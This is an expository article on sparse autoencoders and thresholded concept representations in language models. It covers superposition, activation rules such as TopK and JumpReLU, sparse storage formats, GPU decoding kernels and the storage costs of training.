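# Sparse and thresholded concept representations: keeping only the concepts strongly active at a token

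## Concept scores, sparse codes and thresholds

A sparse concept representation describes a language model's internal state at each point in a text using a few concepts. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 entries. Nearly all of them are nonzero, so the vector is dense, and a single entry rarely stands for anything a person could name. Interpretability researchers therefore convert the vector into scores for concepts, such as "legal language" or "country". Their concept dictionaries have thousands to millions of entries, and they usually keep the few highest scores at each token and set the rest to zero.

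Keeping only the concepts strongly active at a token gives a list short enough to store and read, but the list is incomplete, and it is hard to tell what was lost. A small score set to zero may have been noise, a weak sign of something in the text, or a quantity the model would have used in its next step.

### Concepts as directions

The conversion rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give it, an activation vector x is a weighted sum:

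x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one concept, each fᵢ is a nonnegative number giving how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant offset. Most of the fᵢ are zero at any given token. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might contain "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", and little else.

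A good deal of evidence supports this picture. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activation vectors, and adding a direction to the vector can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. But there are exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles. Each circle needs two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions can only approximate it.

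### Superposition and interference

A 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Models appear to represent far more concepts than that, and the proposed explanation is superposition, in which the concepts' directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, up to all five, along overlapping directions.

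A concept can distort the reading of another only when it is present, so overlap does less harm when few concepts are present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the width needed to read each concept's strength with a single dot product (multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results) when at most k of m concepts are present. For a fixed error, a width of order k² log m is enough. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but the number present together is tightly limited. They also proved that a width close to k² is necessary. More elaborate methods, which search for the sparsest combination that fits the vector, need only a width of order k log(m/k).

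Most tools also score a concept with the dot product. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines the concept activation score as the dot product of the activation vector with the concept's vector. If directions overlap, that score combines the concept's own strength, contributions from every other concept present whose direction is not at right angles to its own, and whatever the vector contains besides concepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which five directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon in a plane, with neighbours 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, each scores 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference. The three absent concepts score −0.5, −0.5 and −1.62, although the correct score for each is zero.

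Setting some scores to zero therefore helps make a crowded space readable. In the smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, one concept raises a single number h by 1 and another lowers it by 1. The readout uses h as the score for the first concept and −h for the second, and replaces negative scores with zero. This gives the right answer except when both concepts are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently at 5% of tokens, then by their formula this readout recovers about 95% of the variation in each concept. The best readout without the zeroing step recovers half, however rare the concepts are. No readout works in every case, though. If three concepts have directions 120° apart and are equally strong, they sum to zero, and the activation vector is the same as if none were present.

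### The sparse autoencoder

Someone who knows which concept they want can fit its direction from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, supplies a whole dictionary of directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activation vector as a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, in these steps:

p = Ex + a  
f = σ(p)  
x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E has one row per dictionary entry. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row and adds the constants in a to get the list p of pre-activations. The function σ then sets small values to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is the ReLU, which removes only negative values; TopK and JumpReLU can also remove positive ones. The decoder matrix D has one column per dictionary entry. The decoder sums these columns, weighted by f, and adds a constant vector c to produce the rebuilt vector x̂. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan,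 Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, while other papers subtract c from x before encoding.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve "feature" for a concept that a human could interpret, since a latent may not match one. A latent is active at a token when its value in f is above zero. The number of active latents is the L0, usually quoted as an average over many tokens. The indices and values of the active latents make up the sparse code, and the set of indices alone is the signature.

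The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make its squared length small while keeping few latents active, two aims that conflict. The error can be large. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, that each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the open dictionaries they review, a linear function of x could predict part of the error. Some of the error may come from concepts for which the dictionary has no latent, and lowering a threshold would not recover those concepts.

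Applying σ also turns different pre-activations into the same zero in the code. These include values near zero, which Bolik and colleagues take as weak alignment with the latent, and strongly negative values, which they interpret as suppression.

### One token by hand

In this example, a model's activation vectors have three entries and the dictionary has four latents. At the token "Canada", the vector contains "country" at strength 2, "North America" at strength 1 and "starts with C" at strength 0.3, but not "legal language". Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives x = (2.6, 0.8, 0.3), with all constants set to zero for simplicity.

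| Latent | Decoder direction | True strength | Dot product with decoder direction | Encoder row | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.6 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 2.0 |
| North America | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 1.0 |
| starts with C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 |
| legal language | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.72 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 |

The plain dot products for "country" and "North America" are too high because the two directions overlap, so each score includes some of the other concept. The encoder rows correct for this because each concept's row is at right angles to the other's decoder direction, so the pre-activations equal the true strengths. Garg and colleagues generalize this by distinguishing a concept's probe vector, which is used for reading, from its representation vector. The probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to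 the other concepts' representation vectors, and it need not equal its own concept's representation vector.

A threshold of 0.8 keeps only "country" and "North America", so the L0 at this token is 2 and the sparse code is {country: 2.0, North America: 1.0}. The rebuilt vector is (2.6, 0.8, 0). The error is (0, 0, 0.3), which comes entirely from dropping "starts with C". Its squared length is about 1.2% of that of x.

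Lowering the threshold increases the error. At 0.5, the "legal language" latent also becomes active, although the concept is absent, and the length of the error grows from 0.3 to 0.51. At 0.2, all four latents are active and the length reaches 0.72. No single threshold can admit the real score of 0.3 and exclude the spurious score of 0.72. With separate thresholds of 0.2 for "starts with C" and 0.8 for the others, the code rebuilds x exactly.

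### Which concepts, and which tokens

The scores for a passage form a table with a row for each token and a column for each concept. One can ask which concepts to keep at a given token, which means comparing numbers along a row. Or one can ask at which tokens a given concept counts as present, which means comparing numbers down a column. People often run these together, and the answers can disagree. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats them as different ways of spending one budget of nonzero entries. Here is an invented table with a budget of three:

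| Token | country | legal language | starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Canadian | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| court | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Keeping the top concept in each row marks "legal language" as active at "the", where its score is 0.5, but inactive at "Canadian", where its score is 0.8. Keeping the top token in each column leaves no concepts active at "the" and makes both "country" and "starts with C" active at "Canadian". Keeping the three largest scores in the whole table selects 2.5, 2.0 and the 0.8 for "legal language" at "Canadian". All three methods keep the two largest scores and differ only in which weaker ones they keep.

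A row-by-row rule is convenient for rebuilding each vector with a fixed number of latents, but it detects concepts poorly because whether a concept counts as present depends on which other concepts are present at that token. For detection, Goldberg and colleagues set one threshold per concept and apply it to every token in every text.

All of these rules assume that larger values matter more. Ayonrinde states this explicitly as the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, a simplifying assumption about which entries contribute most to the reconstruction. The assumption is most doubtful when values are compared across columns, because different latents may not share a scale. Oozeer and Prakash (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, warn of an "activation lottery" in SAEs that select across a batch of tokens, where rare latents with large values crowd out more informative ones with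 smaller values.

### Thresholds learned in training and cut-offs applied afterwards

In the SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, each latent has its own threshold, and training adjusts it together with the encoder and decoder. A pre-activation below the threshold contributes nothing to the reconstructed vector, so training fits the other latents to reconstruct the vector without it. A cut-off applied after training removes activations that passed the SAE's own activation rule and that the decoder was trained to use. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), for example, keeps the N largest SAE activations at each token, zeroes the others, and sums the results over the text to get one vector for a classifier.

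Some SAEs fall between the two. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, train by keeping the largest activations across a batch. That would make a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training they switch to one fixed threshold for all latents. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation from each of a number of batches. A token's code then depends only on that token's activation vector, and the number of active latents varies between tokens. One of their SAEs used a single latent at some tokens and more than 80 at others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same two-stage procedure.

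It helps to know which kind of cutoff produced a zero. A learned threshold is trained to keep activations that improve reconstruction enough to outweigh a penalty on the number of active latents. The training objective does not directly measure whether an activation is informative about the text or has any effect in the model.

### What a discarded weak value might be

Weak concept scores are most commonly read as interference. Elhage and colleagues observed that when feature directions are only almost at right angles, one active feature makes others look slightly active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify their thresholds by noting that an absent concept's pre-activation is low but not always negative, so a plain ReLU lets false positives through. On this reading, the 0.72 for "legal language" at "Canada" is a false positive, and deleting it improves the description.

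A weak value can also be evidence about the text. The score for "starts with C" was only 0.3, but the concept was present. One can test for this by checking whether weak values help predict the labels on a set of labelled texts. Even an inactive latent does not prove that its concept is absent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can be correct even if its encoder never activates it when the concept is present. In one toy experiment, Shi and colleagues report that this happened for 2 of 22 well-matched features in a well-trained dictionary, and for up to 17 in a degraded one.

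The value may also be something the model uses. Testing this requires changing the value and checking whether the output changes. Prediction is not enough, because many properties of the input can be predicted even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ways of forecasting the effect of removing a single latent. Forecasts from gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to a small change in the latent, got the direction of the real effect right far more often than forecasts from probes, which are classifiers fitted to predict a label.

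The size of a component is an unreliable guide to how much the model uses it, whether the component is large or small. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports that many strongly active latents had little influence on the output, as did most weak ones, though a few weak latents may still have carried some. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part was built from 16 directions chosen for their effect on the words the model goes on to produce, and it held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It also tested a small share of a vector's variance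 rather than a latent just under its threshold, but it does show that a small component isn't necessarily unused.

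## What sparse storage and computation save

Storing only the active concepts' scores takes much less space than storing them all. An SAE with 65,536 latents produces 65,536 numbers at every token, and often fewer than a hundred of them are above zero. A program can store those few and rebuild the activation vector from them alone. The savings in computation are smaller, because an ordinary encoder still has to score every latent to find the active ones.

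### Compressed sparse rows

The usual format for such data is compressed sparse row storage, or CSR. Take the tokens "the", "Canadian" and "court" from the earlier example, and suppose the dictionary has eight latents, of which latent 0 is "country", latent 5 is "legal language" and latent 6 is "starts with C". With a threshold of 0.4, the full codes are:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
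|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Canadian | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| court | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

CSR replaces these 24 numbers with three lists:

values: 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.7, 2.5, 0.6  
indices: 5, 0, 5, 6, 5, 6  
row offsets: 0, 1, 4, 6

The values and indices list the active latents token by token. The row offsets give the position, counting from zero, where each token's entries begin, and the last offset is the total number of entries. To read the code for "Canadian", a program looks up the second and third offsets, 1 and 4, and takes entries 1, 2 and 3. These are latent 0 at 2.0, latent 5 at 0.8 and latent 6 at 0.7. A token with no active latents has no entries, so its offset equals the next one.

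The format makes it quick to look up which latents are active at a token. Finding every token at which "legal language" is active is slower, because it means searching the whole list of indices. Someone who mainly needs such searches can compress the columns instead, listing the active tokens for each latent.

### Bytes per token

As a realistic example, one SAE from the open Gemma Scope collection has 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 72. Its input is a vector of 2,304 entries from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. If each value is stored in 16 bits and each index in 32 bits, each active latent takes 6 bytes. The table leaves out the row offset, which adds another 4 to 8 bytes per token.

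| What is stored | Bytes per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full code, zeros included | 131,072 | 131 TB |
| Original activation vector | 4,608 | 4.6 TB |
| Sparse code | 432 | 0.43 TB |
| Signature (indices only) | 288 | 0.29 TB |

The sparse code is about 11 times smaller than the original vector and about 300 times smaller than the full code. There is rarely a reason to store the full code, because anyone with the original vector and the encoder can recompute every score, including the weak ones.

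Each entry of the original vector takes 2 bytes and each active latent takes 6, so the two are equal in size when L0 is a third of the vector's width, or 768 active latents here. L0 would have to rise more than tenfold to reach that, so storage is a weak argument against keeping more latents where the evidence favours a higher L0. Using 16-bit indices, which are just enough to number 65,536 latents, would cut the sparse code to 288 bytes and raise the L0 at which the sizes are equal to 1,152.

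This comparison favors the sparse code because it leaves out the reconstruction error, a dense list of 2,304 numbers. Storing the error alongside the code would eliminate the saving. The decoder matrix also takes about 302 MB at 16 bits, and the sparse codes have to cover about 72,000 tokens before they save that much.

### Multiplications in the encoder and decoder

Scoring one latent takes a dot product of 2,304 multiplications, so scoring all 65,536 takes about 151 million per token. Dense decoding takes another 151 million, nearly all of them by zero. Sparse decoding uses only the directions of the 72 active latents, so it takes 165,888 multiplications.

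In general, for a vector of width d, a dictionary of F latents and k active latents, the total falls from 2dF to d(F + k). *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses the second formula for the amount of computation in a standard TopK SAE. In the Gemma Scope example, the total drops from 302 million to 151 million. Sparse decoding can at most halve the arithmetic, however few latents are active, because the encoder still has to compute all F latents.

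Sparsity can save more computation in training, which also requires gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the constant offset. All of these gradient computations can skip inactive latents. The developers of the TopK SAE calculated a theoretical limit of a sixfold saving, reached when the encoder's scoring step is the only dense operation left. In practice, they found that this step took up much of the computation and the pre-activations much of the memory. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes a variant of the same sparse routines for SAEs that span several layers of a model, which keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers.

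### A sparse decoder for JumpReLU SAEs

Fewer multiplications do not always mean less time. In 2026 a developer released and timed a set of kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor (GPU), for decoding JumpReLU SAEs. The developer wrote them in Triton, a language for GPU programming. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so L0 varies from token to token and the program does not know in advance how much room a code will need. The first version of the kernels works in four steps:

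1. Count: the GPU splits each token's latents into chunks, counts the nonzero values in many chunks at once, and adds up the counts for each token.
2. Allocate: a running total of the counts gives the row offsets. The CPU reads the last offset and reserves exactly that much room for the indices and values.
3. Fill: the GPU goes through the chunks again. Each chunk claims the next free places in its token's part of the lists and writes its active latents there.
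4. Decode: for each token, the GPU fetches the decoder directions of the active latents, multiplies each by its value and adds them up.

In the second step, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to finish counting. A second version of the kernels avoids this wait by skipping the count and reserving the same number of slots for every token, 512 by default. This version uses slightly more memory, and if a token has more active latents than slots, it drops the extra ones without an error message.

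The latents lost in this way can include strongly active ones, even when weaker ones are kept, because which latents are stored depends on the order in which the chunks claim places. Tokens can overflow even when the average L0 is 72, since L0 can vary widely between tokens, as it did in the BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues. An optional check stops the program when a token overflows, but it makes the CPU wait again. The developer recommends either this check or the first version for most uses.

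The following speeds are for the fourth step alone, relative to dense multiplication. The tests used an NVIDIA RTX 4090, batches of 32 tokens, 65,536 latents and vectors of 768 entries.

| Active latents | Share of dictionary | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02% | 25.5× |
| 64 | 0.10% | 12.8× |
| 256 | 0.39% | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 1.56% | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 6.25% | 0.6× |

The sparse kernel becomes slower than dense multiplication somewhere between 1.6% and 6.25% density, even though it still does a small fraction of the arithmetic. With 64 active latents, it does about a thousandth of the multiplications and runs 12.8 times as fast. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, on Sakana AI's work with NVIDIA on sparsity inside language models, attributes the slowdown to scattered entries, which cause irregular memory access on GPUs built for predictable, dense blocks.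 Sakana AI's proposed format sends the 99% of tokens that are highly sparse down a fast path and uses a dense backup matrix for the rest. A token with unusually many active entries then takes longer to process, but its entries need not be dropped.

Building the lists takes up much of the time that sparse decoding saves. With 64 active latents, all the steps together ran 1.9 times as fast as dense decoding in the first version, and in the second version 2.5 times as fast with the overflow check and 7.0 times as fast without it. With 256 tokens in a batch, these speedups fell to 1.7, 2.2 and 3.1, probably because dense multiplication can load a decoder direction once and use it for many tokens.

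The developer also published "end-to-end" results for five real SAEs. For the Gemma Scope SAE described above, the reported speedups are 4.3 times for the first version and, for the second, 5.6 times with the check and 11.4 times without it. The largest is 22.6 times, for a dictionary of 262,144 latents. These figures make sense as speedups of the decoder step, which is how the developer's conclusion describes them, but they cannot plausibly be speedups of the whole SAE. The test replaced only the decoder's multiplication, and the encoder does as many multiplications as a dense decoder. For the whole SAE to run 22.6 times as fast, the encoder would have to take less than 5% of the original time. If the encoder and the dense decoder took equal time, making the decoder 11.4 times faster would make the whole SAE about 1.8 times faster.

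The kernels do not save memory while they run, because they take the full code as input, zeros included, and build the sparse lists from it. In a test with 1,024 tokens, memory use rose slightly, from 482 MB for dense decoding to 483 MB and 486 MB for the two versions. The program saves memory only if it keeps the sparse lists afterwards and deletes the full code.

### Scoring fewer latents

To save more computation, an SAE has to avoid scoring most of its latents, so the ones to score must be selected before their strengths are computed. The Switch SAE, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt at this. It divides the dictionary among several small SAEs, called experts. A router, a small matrix with one row per expert, scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring one. Only that expert scores its latents, keeps the largest values and rebuilds the vector. Training also encourages the router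 to send similar numbers of tokens to each expert.

A Switch SAE with 65,536 latents and 32 experts computes 32 router scores and 2,048 latent scores per token. In tests on GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts reconstructed vectors less accurately than a TopK SAE with the same total number of latents. At equal computation per token, Switch SAEs with 2 to 8 experts had more latents than the TopK SAE and reconstructed vectors more accurately. These comparisons measured the amount of arithmetic rather than running time. The early code apparently scored every expert's latents and then discarded most of the results, which would have cancelled the saving.

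Routing also gives every latent in an unselected expert a zero without scoring it, however strongly its concept is present. If "legal language" and "inside a quotation" belong to different experts, a single token can never activate both. One way around this is for several experts to learn the same concept, and in *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found many near-duplicate latents in Switch SAEs. In their tests, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents did no better than a TopK SAE with 768, although both scored 768 latents per token.

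Xu and colleagues' alternative, the Scale SAE, runs at least two experts per token and picks the largest activations from all of them together. It also trains a factor that exaggerates the differences between the encoder rows within an expert. The Scale SAE cut reconstruction error by 37% to 43% compared with the next-best design, at L0 values from 32 to 128 and with the number of scored latents held at 768. Xu and colleagues also report 99% less redundancy than in existing SAEs of this kind. The advantage over TopK is hard to generalize, because a dictionary of 768 latents for vectors of 768 entries is far smaller than researchers normally use.

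Another approach uses the hierarchy of concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent, such as "dog", a small SAE for more specific concepts, such as "corgi". The encoder scores all the general latents and keeps the top k. For each of these, it projects the activation vector into a space of only a few dimensions, scores the specific latents there and keeps one. Scoring the general latents takes most of the computation, so adding specific ones adds little. On Gemma 2 2B, Muchane and colleagues obtained better reconstruction than with a standard TopK SAE. Scoring specific latents only under the selected general ones is reasonable if the model represents every corgi as a dog, but it makes the first cut-off more consequential, because the encoder drops every breed if "dog" just misses the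 top k.

Kurochkin and colleagues' KronSAE scores every latent but computes fewer dot products. It divides the latents into groups and computes m scores of one kind and n of another for each group. Each pair of scores, u of the first kind and v of the second, defines a latent whose pre-activation is √(uv) if both are positive and zero otherwise, so m + n dot products give m × n latents. With h groups, the amount of computation per token is about d(h(m + n) + k). In their experiments, this cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40%, while explained variance, the share of variation that the SAE reproduces, fell by less than 1%. The effect on explained variance depended on the activation rule. At an L0 of 32, KronSAE raised it slightly with TopK, from 0.809 to 0.814, but lowered it with JumpReLU, from 0.813 to 0.790.

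Mixture-of-experts language models already contain a router, which picks a few of each layer's many subnetworks, called experts, to run at each token. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) attached a dictionary of 512 latents to each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs eight experts per token. Their SAE scores only the latents of those eight, or 4,096 out of 65,536, and keeps up to four per expert. Leaving the other latents unscored is less of a concern here because the dictionaries describe the experts' outputs, and an expert that did not run has no output.

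After ten million training tokens, this SAE explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of latents, which scored all of them at each token, explained 0.481. Part of the difference may come from the model's design, since each expert can write to at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Although the SAE computed fewer scores, it took 1.10 to 1.12 times as long to train as the control. Bistras and Johnson suspect this is partly because data had to be sent to many small dictionaries, but they did not complete a profile.

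For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the designs compare as follows. The settings for the Scale SAE, the hierarchical SAE and KronSAE are illustrative.

| Encoder | Full-width dot products per token | Latents never scored at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65,536 | 0 |
| KronSAE, 4,096 groups with m = n = 4 | 32,768 | 0 |
| Hierarchical, 4,096 general latents with 15 specific ones each, 32 kept, 8-dimensional spaces | 4,352 | 60,960 |
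| One dictionary per model expert, 8 of 128 running | 4,096 | 61,440 |
| Scale SAE, 8 of 256 experts running | 2,304 | 63,488 |
| Switch SAE, 1 of 32 experts running | 2,080 | 63,488 |

### Storing activation vectors for training

Storage needs are largest before an SAE is trained, because the activations can't yet be converted to sparse codes. Training an SAE takes millions to billions of activation vectors, and researchers often save them to disk to train several SAEs without running the language model again. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters.

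Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Dense vectors from one layer for three billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. Sparse codes with an L0 of 72 would take about 1.3 TB at 6 bytes per active latent, but Goodfire needed the dense vectors to train the SAE that could produce such codes.

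Waiting for each vector to reach the disk would have stalled the model, so Goodfire copied the vectors to a spare area of GPU memory and used separate processes to move them to the CPU and write them to disk. A machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in about six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler method on the same hardware.

Training may not need so many different vectors. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of unique vectors. Some SAEs trained on a new vector every time, while others reused a smaller stored set up to 128 times. Explained variance rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues recommend the smallest set that comes within 0.005 of the best explained variance, which in their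 tests was 8 to 64 times smaller than the full set.

Their largest storage saving was for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, trained on 1.28 billion vectors from Llama-3.1 8B. At 8 KiB per vector, storing them all would take 9.54 TiB. Training on 20 million vectors, each used 64 times, worked almost as well and required storing only 152.6 GiB. Larger dictionaries needed more distinct vectors. With about 128,000 latents, the smallest adequate set was 160 million vectors, or 1.19 TiB.

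They describe the value of repetition with a formula. If U unique vectors are each repeated R times after their first use, the set is worth as much as

N = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

fresh vectors, where R* is a constant estimated from the experiments. While R is much smaller than R*, a repeated vector is worth almost as much as a new one. As R grows, N approaches a limit of U(1 + R*). Fitting one constant to all the dictionaries gave R* = 13.7, so no amount of repetition would make a set worth more than 14.7 times its size. A version in which R* shrinks as the dictionary grows fitted better. In that version, doubling the number of latents multiplies R* by about 0.69.

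The levelling-off appeared in early, middle and late layers, in three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and with BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU. It also held for mathematical text and Python code. But the largest models had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far Goodfire could have reduced its 33 TB. The main experiments used only one training run per SAE, so the effect of random variation is unknown.

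Rare concepts are also a concern because explained variance is an average that hardly changes if the SAE misses one. Koriagin and colleagues note that repetition cannot add a concept that the stored set lacks. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs with probability p would be missing from a set of U vectors with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens, that is about 14% with 20 million vectors and practically zero with 1.28 billion. Even when the smaller set includes such a concept, the SAE has to learn a direction and a threshold from only about two examples on average.

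## Rules for choosing the active concepts: TopK and JumpReLU

A latent's threshold depends on the SAE's activation rule, the function σ that sets small pre-activations to zero. The two main rules are TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest pre-activations at each token, and JumpReLU, which keeps every pre-activation above its latent's own threshold. TopK dates from 2013 and JumpReLU from 2019 or earlier, but researchers brought them to language-model SAEs in 2024. Both avoid a fault in the earlier method, which combined a ReLU with a penalty on activation size.

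### ReLU and shrinkage

A ReLU removes only negative values, which on its own leaves too many latents active. Early SAEs therefore added a second term to the training objective:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the activations. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training.

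The L1 penalty lowers every activation, including those that belong in the code. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1, its concept is present at strength a, and its activation is f. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where a and λ are both 1, so the best possible activation is 1/2. With the same λ, a strength of 2 becomes 1.5, and any strength up to 1/2 becomes zero. This effect, known as shrinkage, reduces weak activations by the largest proportion.

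Scaling the activations back up after training does not fully solve the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions that the SAE learns. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation values that rebuilt each vector best. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the SAE's own, as expected from shrinkage. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Even with the corrected values, the ReLU SAEs rebuilt vectors less accurately than the TopK SAEs.

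Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, which separates detecting a concept from estimating its strength. Its encoder computes two pre-activations for each latent, using the same direction but different scales and offsets. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, which determines whether the latent is active, while the second gives its strength. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction, although each training step took up to 50% more computation.

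### TopK

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder is

f = TopK(E(x − c))

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the surviving values down. The researcher also sets the L0 directly, instead of trying values of λ until the L0 comes out right.

Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as those that have not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

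They also fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the error of GPT-4 autoencoders with n latents, of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average vector. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so it remains however large the dictionary becomes. The formula gives these values:

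| Dictionary | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million latents | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limit as the dictionary grows | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling k in the smaller dictionary lowers the error by 0.08, about two thirds of the reduction from making the dictionary 128 times larger at k = 32. Extra latents also help more when k is larger. Doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128. The formula applies only when k is far below the width of the vector, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width.

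Gao and colleagues did not expect the second term. They suggest that activation vectors may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which is very hard for an autoencoder to model. Some of the discarded remainder may therefore be noise, but we cannot tell how much from the fit.

A more direct test is to run the language model on the rebuilt vectors. When Gao and colleagues substituted the 16-million-latent autoencoder's output into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same result looks much better on the usual measure, where the autoencoder scored 98.2% on a scale from 0% (the loss with the activation vector replaced by zeros) to 100% (the original loss). Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute because zeroing the vector does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The missing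 part of the vector clearly mattered to GPT-4's predictions, but the test does not distinguish latents that fell outside the top k from concepts that had no latent.

### Were the weak activations spurious?

Gao and colleagues also present evidence that TopK removes spurious activations. They used a version of Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a latent by the token patterns that trigger it. For each of up to 16 passages that activate the latent, the method finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter.

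They tested these simple patterns on other passages, comparing TopK and ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar L0 on GPT-2 small. Recall, the share of a latent's activations that its pattern predicted, was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU. Precision, the share of predicted activations that occurred, was only slightly lower.

Gao and colleagues consider these unexplained activations spurious, which is plausible but not certain. Neuron to Graph can describe only very simple patterns, so a weak activation that reflects the topic of a whole paragraph would also count as unexplained.

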